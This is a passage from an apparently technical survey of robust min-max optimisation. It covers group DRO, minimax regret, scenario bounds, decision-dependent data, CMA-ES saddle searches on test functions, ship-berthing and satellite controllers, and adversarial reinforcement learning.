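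The proof assumes small steps and weights that settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide neural networks, whose predictions approach those of ordinarily trained networks as the width grows. In linear classification with a logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, whatever the weights.

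Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. When a wide network's regularised training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO in an experiment with six images of handwritten digits. All three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 they reached different ones and the training loss stayed above zero. The theory also assumes very long training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early lets these methods beat ERM on some easy tasks.

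*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the weak effect of importance weights on such classifiers to the exponential tail of the usual classification losses. In a simplified case, two training examples with weights 9 and 1 share a fixed total margin, where each example's margin m is the distance by which the model gets it right. At the optimum, their weighted slopes are equal. With a loss of e^(−m), the margins then differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, which becomes negligible relative to their size as both grow. With a loss of 1/m, the first margin is three times the second however large they are. In the paper's experiments on two image datasets, weighted losses with such polynomial tails consistently did better than weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss.

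### Noisy distributions and minimax regret

A high loss under some distribution may come from noise that no design can remove. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with an outcome that is 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise, where y lies between 1/2 and 1. If the design x is a single number that predicts the outcome, its expected squared error is

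f(x, y) = (x − y)² + y(1 − y)

The second term is the noise, which is largest at y = 1/2. DRO's prediction is the same value, x = 1/2, and the pair (1/2, 1/2) is a global saddle point. But if y is 1, the outcome is certain, and a prediction of 1 would have had no error.

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret instead. Regret is the loss of x minus the lowest loss any design could reach under the same y, so here it is (x − y)². The worst regret is smallest at x = 3/4, halfway between the extreme values of y.

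| Prediction x | Loss at y = 1/2 | Loss at y = 1 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (DRO) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 3/4 (minimax regret) | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

Minimax regret is still a min-max problem, but the adversary prefers conditions in which a better design was available. This can remove a saddle point. At x = 3/4, the regret is equally high at y = 1/2 and y = 1, and the designer would change x if y were fixed at either value. A saddle search finds x = 1/2 on the original loss but nothing on the regret unless the adversary can randomise.

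Regret is not always the better criterion, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the losses of three designs under two distributions are:

| Design | Loss under first | Loss under second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects B, whose loss is 0.01 lower than C's under the first distribution but 0.50 higher under the second. DRO selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects B because design A has a loss of 0 under the first distribution, which gives both B and C high regret there.

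They also prove that, with high probability, a model learned from n examples has regret under every distribution in the set of at most the lowest worst-case regret achievable in the model class, plus an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem assumes a bounded loss and a finite list of candidate distributions, none of which makes any outcome more than B times as common as in training. The error grows with B. Like an f-divergence ball, the list cannot include distributions with conditions that have zero probability in training.

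### Guarantees from past conditions

A designer can avoid guessing a radius if future conditions come from the same random source as past ones. Suppose the designer tests a finished design under 99 new conditions drawn independently from that source. The chance that the next condition gives a higher loss than all 99 is at most 1%, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the worst. The argument fails if the designer used the same 99 conditions to choose the design.

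The scenario approach corrects for this by counting how many of the sampled conditions, or scenarios, determine the solution. Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025), in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, apply it to problems in which each scenario limits the values allowed for x and y. They solve the problem using only values allowed in every sampled scenario, then bound the probability that a new scenario rules out the solution. If 5 of 500 scenarios are enough to reproduce the solution, their bound is about 3.3%, with 99% confidence.

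The result covers global minimax points, and also approximate stationary points if the sets of allowed values are convex. Neither player's loss has to be convex or concave. However, if a solution remains feasible after new scenarios are added, the method must still return that solution, and GDA might not.

More importantly for robustness, the bound applies only to feasibility and does not limit the loss in a new scenario. If one scenario allows winds of up to 10 metres per second and another allows up to 20, the adversary in this formulation can only use winds of up to 10. The solution remains feasible in a future scenario that allows 20, but the loss may be much higher than the solver reported.

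Li, Xu and colleagues bound the loss by treating distributions themselves as random draws. In their example, a café chain must decide how much of a new coffee to stock. It has no sales data for the new coffee, but it has data for similar products. If the new coffee's demand distribution is drawn from the same source as theirs, the existing data show how much demand distributions tend to vary.

The method represents each past distribution as a point in a space where distance measures how different two distributions are. It then finds a small ball that contains most of the points, and a parameter ν caps the share left outside. The distributions inside the ball form the uncertainty set. As the number of past distributions M grows, the probability that a new distribution lies in the set approaches a value of at least 1 − ν, even with only a few observations from each past distribution. Whenever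 the new distribution is in the set, the coverage bound applies to every design.

For finite M, the theorem enlarges the ball by a margin γ and guarantees coverage of at least

1 − ν − c/(γ√M) − √(ln(1/β)/(2M))

where c is a constant and β is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ν = 0.1, β = 0.05 and M = 50, the last term alone is 0.17, so the guaranteed coverage is below 73%. With 1,000 past distributions the limit is about 86%. Choosing a larger γ improves the guarantee but makes the design more cautious.

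The guarantee does not automatically apply to the computed worst case. To make the problem solvable, Li, Xu and colleagues restrict the adversary to a finite list of outcomes, which shrinks the set of distributions it can choose from. The computed worst case can therefore be lower than the true one.

### When the design changes the data

So far the new distribution has not depended on the design x, but people and machines often respond to a design. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past a new filter, and a new controller can push a nonlinear machine to speeds where the linear model used for tuning no longer fits. *Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wood and Dall'Anese, 2023) studies min-max problems in which the data distribution depends on both x and y. One of its examples is a company that sets prices for charging electric cars in competition with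 a rival.

A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Let x be the company's price increase, y the rival's move and w the average demand. The company's loss is

x² − wx + xy − y²

where a negative loss is a profit. At x = 0, demand is 5. With w fixed at 5, the saddle point is (2, 1) and the company expects a profit of 5. But suppose the price increase cuts demand to w = 5 − 2.5x. At x = 2 demand falls to 0, and the company makes a loss of 5. With y = 1 and no demand, the best choice would now be x = −1/2, so (2, 1) is not a saddle point for the new data.

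The usual response is to retrain on the new data. Here, a demand of 0 gives a new saddle point at x = 0, which brings demand back to 5, so retraining alternates between x = 0 and x = 2 forever. Moving halfway to the new solution gives x = 1, where demand is 2.5 and the saddle point for that demand is again x = 1. Wood and Dall'Anese call such a point an equilibrium point and show that one exists if the loss is convex in x and concave in y, both sets are convex and compact, and the distribution changes continuously with the decisions.

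An equilibrium point need not be a saddle point of the true problem, in which a change of x also changes the data. Substituting w = 5 − 2.5x into the loss gives

3.5x² − 5x + xy − y²

which has its saddle point at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. That design guarantees a profit of 1.67, compared with 1.25 at the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, the company sees no reason to change its price because it treats demand as fixed.

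Finding the true saddle point requires knowing how the data respond, or experimenting with different designs. Even if the loss is convex-concave for fixed data, the problem may not be convex-concave once the data respond, and it may then have no saddle point. Wood and Dall'Anese give a condition on the response that preserves strong convexity and concavity, and show that under this condition an algorithm using only observed losses can approximate the saddle point.

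The coverage bound still holds if the set contains the distribution the chosen design produces. The company could allow for any demand between 0 and 5, whatever the price. But its lowest worst-case loss would then be 0, at x = 0, whereas modelling how demand responds would guarantee a profit of 1.67.

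## Experiments on functions whose worst case is known

For a simulator, nobody can compute F(x) exactly, so an engineer who finds a saddle point can only check it by searching for worse conditions. When a test function has a formula for F, the experimenter can evaluate F at the returned design and subtract its lowest attainable value to measure how far the search fell short.

One of the functions that Akimoto and colleagues use shows what such a check can reveal. It has 50 design parameters and 20 uncertainty parameters, all between −1 and 5. If s is the average of the design parameters and Σy is the sum of the uncertainty parameters, the loss is

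½ min(‖x‖², ‖x − 4‖²) + s·Σy − ½‖y‖²

where x − 4 means subtracting 4 from every parameter. The worst y for a given design has every entry equal to s, which gives

F(x) = ½ min(‖x‖², ‖x − 4‖²) + 10s²

The lowest worst-case loss is 0, at x = 0, and (0, 0) is a global saddle point. Both gradients are also zero when every parameter in x and y equals 20/7, or about 2.86. This second point is also a strict saddle point, but its worst-case loss is 114. Searching for a worse y exposed the bad design in the two-cluster example, but it would find none here, because 114 is already the worst case for this design. Only the formula for F shows that another design achieves 0.

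### Testing the step-size limit

Akimoto and colleagues first tested their theory on a function that meets all its assumptions,

½‖x‖² + xᵀy − ½‖y‖²

with ten parameters per player. The theory predicts that the method of partial best responses converges fastest at a step size of η = 0.5 and fails at η = 1, where each player moves all the way to its best response.

The method has two versions. One, Adversarial-CMA-ES, needs no gradients. Each player uses a random search called CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a normal distribution around the current point, keeps those that are at least as good, and reshapes the distribution towards directions that have worked. With ten parameters, one call to this search takes about 275 evaluations of the loss. The other version uses a gradient-based optimiser and needs only about five evaluations per call.

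Each setting had 50 runs, and a run succeeded when the suboptimality gap fell to 0.00001. At η = 1 every run of both versions failed. Below the limit, the number of evaluations was nearly proportional to

1/(r(2 − r)), where r = η/0.5

By this formula, a step size of one eighth of the best value makes the search about 4.3 times as expensive.

Adjusting η automatically took at most about three times as many evaluations as using the best fixed value in the median case, though some runs took a few times longer than the median. Akimoto reported a similar overhead in 2021 for an earlier version with a simpler random search. The extra evaluations are reasonable when the best step size is unknown and a run with a bad guess may never converge.

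The number of rounds also grew with the interaction between the players, as predicted, and did not depend on the number of parameters. In the gradient-free version, the number of evaluations per round did grow with the number of parameters. These results confirm the theory where it applies, but few simulators have a loss shaped like this one.

### Six functions and four methods

A second experiment covered six functions, f2 to f7, each with 50 design parameters and 20 uncertainty parameters between −1 and 5. The robust design is x = 0 in every case, although for f6 any design whose parameters average zero does equally well.

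| Function | Loss f(x, y) | Worst-case objective F(x) | Shape at the solution | Adversarial-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2 | ½‖x‖² + s·Σy − ½‖y‖² | ½‖x‖² + 10s² | Strict saddle | Converged |
| f3 | ½ min(‖x‖², ‖x − 4‖²) + s·Σy − ½‖y‖² | ½ min(‖x‖², ‖x − 4‖²) + 10s² | Strict saddle | Converged |
| f4 | ½‖x‖² + s·Σy − ¼‖y‖⁴ | ½‖x‖² + 5.5\|s\|^(4/3) | No curvature in y | Failed |
| f5 | ‖x‖·Σy/50 | 2‖x‖ | Constant in y | Probably converged |
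| f6 | s·Σy − ½‖y‖² | 10s² | Constant in x | Probably failed |
| f7 | ½‖x‖² + s·Σy | ½‖x‖² plus 100s, or 20\|s\| if s < 0 | Constant in y | Failed |

The "probably" is there because Akimoto and colleagues list f6 both among the functions on which Adversarial-CMA-ES converged and among those on which every method failed. The first mention is most likely a slip for f5, because they explain why the methods should fail on f6, and f5 is otherwise missing from their account of Adversarial-CMA-ES's results.

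On f3, the search reached the better of the two saddle points even with restarts switched off. A purely local search could have stopped at the other one. A search that looks further leaves that point because designs near x = −1 have a far lower loss when every y is fixed at 20/7.

Akimoto and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that draws 10 or 100 random conditions once and minimises the largest loss over them. The baseline approached the solution on f5 but failed on f2 and f3. The entries of a random y average 2, so Σy is about 40 and almost never negative. On f5, any condition with a positive sum makes x = 0 the best design, so a single draw is enough. On f2, the worst condition for x = 0 is y = 0, which is far from every draw. The sampled conditions all favour a negative average s, so the baseline moves away from the robust design.

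The other two competitors, MMDE and COEVA, are coevolutionary methods, which typically evolve designs and conditions against each other and score each design by the harm the current conditions do to it. Neither MMDE nor COEVA converged on f2 or f3, and both did worse than the random sample.

The number of parameters is a more likely cause of COEVA's poor results on f2 than cycling. Akimoto and colleagues point out that earlier tests of coevolutionary methods used at most two parameters per player, and good results on such small problems evidently did not carry over to larger ones. Full best responses can cause cycling, and COEVA comes from one of the two earlier papers whose approach corresponds to η = 1, but the players in f2 interact only weakly. The formula 2ac/(ac + b²) gives a step limit of about 1.43 for f2, so exact best responses would converge even at η = 1.

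### Flat saddle points

According to Akimoto and colleagues, the robust designs of f6 and f7 are not part of a saddle point, which would explain why a saddle search misses them. Their own definition contradicts this. For f6,

f(0, y) = −½‖y‖² ≤ 0 = f(x, 0)

and for f7,

f(0, y) = 0 ≤ ½‖x‖² = f(x, 0)

Both inequalities of the definition hold for every x and y, so (0, 0) is a global saddle point of both functions. It isn't strict, because f6 has the same value for every design x when y = 0, and f7 has the same value for every condition y when x = 0.

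Flatness makes such a point hard to reach because the best responses jump. In f7, the worst y has every entry at 5 when s is slightly positive and at −1 when s is slightly negative. In f6, the designer's best response jumps. With y fixed, the loss is linear in x, so the best design is at one end of the range or the other, however close Σy is to zero. The players keep overshooting unless their steps shrink as they approach the solution.

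The step-size formula is a reason for the same caution, since its limit falls to zero when either player's curvature does. The formula also explains the behavior on f4, where the saddle point is unique but the curvature in y vanishes. The worst y has entries of about 0.037 when s is 0.001, and about 0.0037, or 3,700 times s, when s is 0.000001.

But flatness does not always cause failure. At x = 0, f5 is also constant in y, but x = 0 is the best design against every condition with a positive sum, so the designer has no reason to change x when y changes. Failure comes from flatness combined with a best response that changes abruptly, so an engineer whose saddle search keeps oscillating cannot conclude that the problem has no saddle point.

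The archive of harmful conditions helps for the loss xy but did not help on f7. The algorithm adds a condition to the archive only after a restart or when it randomly draws a condition more harmful than the one its search has found. Restarts were off, and with 20 uncertainty parameters, such draws may have been too rare.

Miyagi, Miyauchi and colleagues (2023) correct the classification in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolutionary Strategy with Worst-Case Ranking Approximation for Min–Max Optimization*. They distinguish strict saddle points, weak saddle points and solutions that are not saddle points, and they put functions of the same form as f7 in the weak category. Their claim that x = 0 forms a saddle point with every y is slightly too strong, because in f7 the designer would move x away from 0 whenever the entries of y do not sum to zero. The weights in the earlier group DRO example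 had the same feature.

### Ranking designs by their worst case

Instead of searching for a saddle point, one can minimise the worst-case loss F directly, which works the same way whether the solution is a flat saddle point or not a saddle point at all. For the loss xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, a saddle search circles the solution, but F is just |x|. The obstacle is the computation needed to find a worst case for every candidate design.

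Miyagi, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Min–Max Continuous Optimization Using CMA-ES with Worst-case Ranking Approximation*, reduce this computation by estimating each design's worst case only accurately enough to put the designs in roughly the right order. This is enough because their version of CMA-ES draws a batch of designs, ranks them, and uses only this ranking to move its distribution towards the better ones.

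The method keeps a set of searches over y running from one batch to the next, each storing the most harmful condition it has found so far. For each new design, it tests all of these conditions, picks the worst and continues the search from there. This saves work because successive batches contain similar designs, which usually have similar worst cases.

The searches then run in rounds. After each round, the method compares the new ranking with the previous one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It stops when the correlation exceeds 0.7, which means about 85% of pairs are in the same order as before. If two searches reach nearly the same condition, it restarts one of them at random so that the set can hold worst cases far apart from each other.

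A stable ranking can still be wrong. If every search is stuck at a local maximum, another round changes little, so the method stops with the wrong ranking.

### What direct minimisation gained and cost

Miyagi and colleagues compared the method with Adversarial-CMA-ES and a form of GDA that estimates gradients from differences in the loss. They used eight functions with 20 parameters per player, all between −3 and 3. Each method had 20 runs per function and up to 20 million evaluations per run. A run succeeded if F came within 0.000001 of its minimum.

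The effect of interaction was clearest on

½‖x‖² + b·xᵀy − ½‖y‖²

| Interaction b | Step-size limit 2/(1 + b²) | Saddle searches | Worst-case ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Converged, with fewer evaluations | Converged |
| 3 | 0.2 | Converged, with fewer evaluations | Converged |
| 10 | 0.02 | Failed | Converged |
| 30 | 0.002 | Failed | Converged |
| 100 | 0.0002 | Failed | Converged |

Until they failed, the saddle searches needed a number of evaluations roughly proportional to b², while the number needed for worst-case ranking grew only like the logarithm of b. While the worst y stays within its range, F is (1 + b²)‖x‖²/2. Increasing b makes F steeper but doesn't change how the designs rank.

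Adversarial-CMA-ES failed at b = 10, though by extrapolation it should have succeeded within the budget. Miyagi and colleagues suspect that the limits on y caused the failure. Once a design parameter is more than 0.3 from zero, the matching entry of the worst y is at 3 or −3, so the function behaves like xᵀy, on which this method circles. They also admit that the GDA variant failed because they had not tuned its step sizes, so its results are weak evidence of what a well-tuned version could do.

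Worst-case ranking succeeded in every run on the flat saddle points xᵀy and ½‖x‖² + xᵀy, where both competing methods always failed. The same happened on two functions with kinks and on one with fourth powers in place of squares. Raising b from 1 to 100 at most about doubled the computation required on these last three functions.

One of the competitors' failures is puzzling. The function

½‖x + 1‖² + xᵀy/10

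has a saddle point where every design parameter is −0.7 and every entry of y is −3. Miyagi and colleagues blame the lack of curvature in y. But the worst y stays at −3 for every design close to the solution, so with accurate best responses the partial-step method should settle there at any step size up to 1. How the searches handle the edge of the range may matter more than the shape of the function.

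### Solutions outside every saddle

Only one of the eight functions had a solution that was not a saddle point, and worst-case ranking failed on it:

½‖x‖² + xᵀy + ½‖y‖²

The loss curves upwards in y, so the adversary does best at the corners of its range. With 20 uncertainty parameters there are 2²⁰ corners, or about a million, and for any design inside its range each corner is a local maximum. Where a local search starts largely determines which corner it reaches. The estimated worst cases therefore depend as much on the starting points as on the quality of the designs, which makes the ranking unreliable. Without the term ½‖y‖², the same function has one worst corner for almost every design, and the method succeeds.

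The 2022 results therefore show that ranking by worst case works on problems with flat saddle points and strong interaction, but not that it finds robust designs outside saddle points, which the method is meant to do.

The 2023 version adds restarts, a local search and a choice between CMA-ES and estimated gradients for the search over y. It also adds two functions without a saddle point at the solution. In one dimension, the first amounts to

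x² − 2(y − x)²

The robust design is x = 0, and a saddle search rejects it, as with the earlier loss −x² + 5xy − y². But each design x has a single worst case, y = x, which changes smoothly with x, so a method that tracks the worst case can find the robust design.

The other adapts the loss (x + sin πy)² from earlier so that the two worst cases have different strengths. A positive y can add up to 2.72 to x before squaring, and a negative y can subtract up to 0.37. The robust design is x ≈ −1.18, where both worst cases are equally harmful and the loss is about 2.38. The search has to keep track of both, because the best design against either one alone is a different x.

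Miyagi and colleagues conclude that the extended method can handle problems with strong interaction and problems where strong convexity and concavity fail. This requires almost every design to have a single worst case that varies continuously, the search over y to find the global maximum efficiently, and CMA-ES to be able to minimise F. They describe the last two conditions as "more like our hope", since nobody can confirm them in advance for a black-box problem.

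### Between test functions and real systems

The same research group produced most of this evidence. Akimoto is an author of the papers on both Adversarial-CMA-ES and worst-case ranking, and each paper uses functions that suit its argument. *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (2026) lists both as existing methods for min-max problems, which it treats as a special case of bilevel optimisation. In bilevel optimisation, one problem contains another, and the two need not have opposite goals. Antoniou and Papa have applied a bilevel form of CMA-ES directly to min-max problems, but according to the same paper, they think this use of bilevel methods needs more research.

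The functions are also simpler than their size suggests, because in f2, f3, f4, f6 and f7 the players affect each other only through the average of x and the sum of y. A simulator may have many separate interactions of different strengths, and the worst condition may jump several times as the design changes.

None of these experiments tests the uncertainty set, because the experimenter evaluates F over the same Y that the search used.

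Failure on a test function is more informative than success. If a method misses the solution of f2, which has a single smooth worst case, an engineer has little reason to trust it on a harder problem with as many parameters. Success on f2 doesn't show how the method behaves when several conditions tie for worst. Miyagi and colleagues expect such ties in their ship-berthing simulator, because wind towards the berth and wind away from it require different controls. F has no formula in the simulator, so engineers can only check a controller by searching again for bad weather.

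## Simulated controllers under uncertain dynamics

The ship-berthing problem, which led Akimoto and colleagues to develop their saddle search, tests it on a realistic simulator.

### Berthing a model ship

The simulated vessel is a 3-metre model of the ship Esso Osaka. Its target is half a metre from the berth's edge. The vessel starts about 12 metres along the berth from the target and 3.5 metres farther out, and has 200 seconds to reach it. Every 10 seconds the controller receives the vessel's position, heading and speeds, but no information about the wind, and sets the rudder, the propeller and two side thrusters. The controller is a neural network with 99 parameters that roughly divides the possible states into nine regions and stores a command for each.

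The cost is the average squared error in the six variables that describe the ship's final state. If any corner of the ship crosses the berth's edge, the cost rises by more than 10, so a cost below 10 means there was no collision.

Akimoto and colleagues used three uncertainty sets. In the first, a steady wind of up to 0.5 metres per second can blow from any direction. In the second, a 0.5 metre-per-second wind blows straight towards the berth, but each of the ten coefficients that convert wind into force on the ship can be up to 10% too high or too low. The third combines both kinds of uncertainty.

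They ran the saddle search 20 times on each set, with a million simulations per run. They compared it with their earlier baseline of 100 fixed random conditions and with tuning the controller to a single condition, either no wind or the onshore wind. They estimated a finished controller's worst case by searching for harmful conditions from 100 random starting points.

Every controller tuned to a single condition had a cost below 0.001 in that condition, but a cost above 10 in the worst wind, which means that it hit the berth. The best controllers from four of the methods show how much robustness costs:

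| Best controller tuned to | Cost at the reference condition | Estimated worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| No wind | 0.0000007 | 489 in the worst wind |
| Any wind, by saddle search | 0.048 | 0.15 in the worst wind |
| Onshore wind, estimated coefficients | 0.000001 | 14 with the worst coefficients |
| Onshore wind, any coefficients, by saddle search | 0.0002 | 0.0005 with the worst coefficients |

The reference condition is no wind for the first two rows, and the onshore wind with the estimated coefficients for the last two. A cost of 0.048 means that the ship stops at most about 0.54 metres from its target. The limit is about a metre for a cost of 0.15 and about 5 centimetres for 0.0005. So a controller that handles any wind is less accurate in calm conditions, while making a controller robust to uncertainty in the coefficients barely reduces its accuracy.

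The best run says little about how reliable a method is. The number of collision-free controllers out of 20 was:

| Tuned on | Tested on the worst | Saddle search | 100 fixed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Wind | 4 | 3 |
| Wind and coefficients | Wind | 11 | 1 |
| Coefficients | Coefficients | 20 | 11 |
| Wind and coefficients | Wind and coefficients | 5 | 0 |

The saddle search had a clear advantage over the fixed samples when the ten coefficients were uncertain, but did no better when only wind speed and direction were. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that 100 samples may be too few to represent ten dimensions. Setting each coefficient to its highest or lowest value already gives 1,024 combinations. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least as wide as 20 against 11 would have a probability of about 0.1% by Fisher's exact test. For 5 against 0 the probability is about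 5%, so that result is less certain.

A success rate of 4 in 20 can still be useful, because an engineer can run the search 20 times, test every result and keep the best. But the test can miss a harmful condition, so "collision-free" means only that the test's 100 searches found no collision.

### Why a wider set gave better controllers

Controllers tuned on both kinds of uncertainty survived the worst wind 11 times, compared with 4 times for those tuned on wind alone. This is surprising because preparing for more conditions should make a controller more cautious and, if anything, worse on the smaller set of conditions.

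The result shows that the search on wind alone often failed to find the design with the lowest worst-case cost over all winds. By definition, no controller tuned on the wider set could beat that design on worst-case cost in wind, so at least 16 of the 20 runs on wind alone ended far from the optimum.

Akimoto and colleagues' possible explanation is that adding the coefficients makes the controller more cautious about the force of the wind, since both kinds of uncertainty affect that force. The controller may then keep a safer distance from the berth, though with less final accuracy. This margin could let it avoid the berth even if the search stops short of the best design. With only 20 runs per method, the effect could still be partly luck, since a gap as wide as 11 against 4 would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

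On the wider set itself, only 5 of the 20 controllers avoided a collision in the worst combination of wind and coefficients. Akimoto and colleagues think longer runs with more restarts might help. They also propose dividing the winds by direction, tuning one controller for each group, and choosing between them according to the wind measured on the day. Dividing the coefficients the same way would not work, because a ship cannot measure them as it approaches the berth.

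These tests used the same simulator and ranges as the tuning. None of the three sets includes gusts, currents or errors in the water-resistance coefficients. The closest thing to a test outside the training set used controllers tuned on the coefficients in a fixed onshore wind. In the worst wind from any direction, these controllers did worse than controllers trained on such winds. Robustness to one kind of uncertainty therefore did not carry over to another, even within one simulator.

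Widening every range is not a good general remedy either. Akimoto and colleagues warn that a box of independent ranges includes extreme combinations that may never occur, and that preparing for them makes the controller worse for no benefit.

### Searching for rare worst cases

*Worst-case search in constrained uncertainty space for robust H∞ synthesis* (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint on y that excludes physically impossible combinations of values. The benchmark is a simulated satellite with two large flexible solar panels, 43 uncertain mechanical properties and a controller with 72 parameters. Only about 22% of the box of values for these properties describes a satellite that could physically exist. With the constraint, the controller does not have to prepare for the rest.

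The remaining set is still too large to search exhaustively. One option is to sample it at random. If a share ε of all conditions is worse than anything in the sample, then every one of N independent draws has missed that share, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. Keeping this probability below γ requires

N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε and γ both at 1%, 459 samples are enough, however many uncertain parameters there are. But the remaining 1% of conditions could be disastrous. Suppose a satellite becomes unstable only when ten particular properties are all in the upper half of their ranges. If the properties vary independently, this happens in one condition out of 1,024, and 459 samples have only about a 36% chance of including one.

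Kassarian and colleagues therefore start a local search from the worst sample, or divide the samples into batches and start one search from the worst of each. The statistical guarantee still holds, because a local search can only replace the worst sample with something worse. They report that combining sampling with local search finds rare worst cases more consistently than sampling alone. To see how close one controller could come to instability, they ran 100 local searches from random points, and the searches ended at several different local optima. Each search took 4.7 seconds on average, so repeating them is practical.

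The analysis also explains why the adversary's search can be easier than the designer's in H-infinity control. The worst case is the highest of several peaks at different frequencies. The adversary can raise it by raising any one of the peaks tied for highest, but the designer has to lower all of them at once, and lowering one may raise another. The adversary can therefore use a standard method for smooth problems despite the objective's kinks, while the designer needs a specialised one.

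To design a controller, engineers keep a list of harmful conditions, much like the archive in the saddle search. They tune the controller against every condition on the list, search for a new condition that violates the requirements, add it, and repeat until the search finds no serious violation. This approach does not need a saddle point, because it tunes the controller against several conditions at once, but the result still depends on how thorough the search is. An older technique, μ-analysis, gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the worst case. The underlying problem is NP-hard, which limits the use of μ-analysis on large systems, and the standard version treats the parameter ranges as independent.

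### When alternating training destabilises a controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error to maximize total reward, so the loss is the negative of that total. Morimoto and Doya introduced an adversary into this kind of training in 2005, drawing on H-infinity control. The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto, Davidson, Sukthankar and Gupta proposed in 2017. An adversary learns to disturb a simulated robot while the policy learns to do the robot's task despite the disturbances. Training alternates between improving the adversary against a fixed policy and improving the policy against a fixed adversary.

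Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge the method's empirical success but show that taking turns can fail even on a linear system with a quadratic cost. In their example the state s follows

next s = 2.7s − 0.45u − 0.15w

where u is the controller's action and w the disturbance. Both respond in proportion to the state, with u = −xs and w = −ys, so x is the design and y the adversary's choice. Each step therefore multiplies the state by

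m = 2.7 + 0.45x + 0.15y

and the system is stable if m is between −1 and 1. The cost at each step is s² + u² − 2.07w², where the last term charges the adversary for its effort. Adding up all the steps from a starting state of 1 gives

f(x, y) = (1 + x² − 2.07y²) / (1 − m²)

whenever the system is stable. The global saddle point is at about (−5.50, 0.88), with a cost of 34.

Without a disturbance, any x between about −8.2 and −3.8 keeps the system stable, but only values between about −6.7 and −4.9 have a finite worst-case cost. Zhang and colleagues call these controllers robustly stabilising. The starting point x = −4.6, y = 0 is in the first range but outside the second, and its cost is 37. As the adversary improves y, the cost reaches 103 at y = 2 and grows without limit as y approaches 2.47, where m reaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and its training pushes the system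 into instability.

Starting with a robustly stabilising controller is not enough if the two sides take turns. At x = −6.6 the adversary has a best reply, y = −2.56, and the cost is 54. Now fix this y and let the designer improve x:

| x | Cost against y = −2.56 |
|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54 |
| −5 | 12 |
| −4 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | −0.8 |
| Approaching −2.92 | Falls without limit |

The cost falls without limit because it subtracts a penalty for the adversary's effort. A larger state produces larger disturbances, which increase the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds the designer's own costs, the designer lowers the total by letting the state grow. The designer is exploiting the fact that the adversary is held fixed, since an adversary that could respond would have changed its behaviour long before this point.

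Under standard conditions, every stationary point of this kind of game is a saddle point. The difficulty therefore lies in the path the algorithm takes to reach one. Zhang and colleagues propose finding the adversary's best reply to the current controller, taking one small step in x, and repeating. They prove that if the first controller is robustly stabilising and the steps are small enough, every later controller is also robustly stabilising and the method converges to the robust solution. An engineer can check the starting controller by solving a standard convex optimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues also develop ways to find a suitable starting controller if the first choice fails.

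The proof covers known linear systems and exact gradients. With a real robot, errors in the estimated gradients would make it harder to keep the controller stable. An unstable controller can also damage the robot, so the controllers tried during training matter as much as the final one.

### A false equilibrium in a pursuit

Training can also converge to a false equilibrium. This happens when the evader fails to escape in the pursuit-evasion problem of Chinchilla and colleagues. They use model predictive control, which plans several moves ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. At a false equilibrium, either the pursuit the evader planned for is not even locally the worst one for the evader, or the evader could do better with a slightly different plan.

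A smaller example from the same paper shows how an algorithm can be drawn to such a point. The loss is

f(x, y) = 1.5x² − 4xy + y²

The loss curves upward in y, so y = 0 is the least harmful condition for x = 0. With no limit on y, the worst case is infinite for every design. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0). One correction subtracts 4 from the curvature in y, changing it from 2 to −2, so that each quadratic approximation has a finite min-max solution. But from (0, 1) the corrected method moves to about (0.73, 0.55), then to about (0.40, 0.30), and converges to (0, 0).

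Adding curvature in x as well fixes this. For this loss, adding more than 11 makes the search move away from (0, 0). The extra curvature slows the designer, so the adversary can move away from its least harmful choice before the designer's next move draws it back. In GDA, a larger ratio r between the players' speeds has a similar effect.

Careless corrections can also drive the search away from a good solution. For −0.25x² + xy − 0.5y², the point (0, 0) is a local minimax point. Adding 0.3 to the curvature in x and subtracting 3 from the curvature in y gives a valid approximation, but the search then spirals away from that point, roughly doubling its distance at each step. Without the correction, Newton's method would reach the solution in one step.

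### Worst-case training against domain randomisation

The main alternative to an adversary is domain randomisation, which draws new physical parameters at random for each training episode and maximises the average reward. It does not require a search for a worst case or the existence of a saddle point.

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues) compared it with a min-max method called M2TD3. M2TD3 trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward from the robot's state, its action and the physical parameters y. The policy is then updated to raise the predicted reward, while y is updated to lower it. Updating both at the same time avoids the cycling that full best responses can cause.

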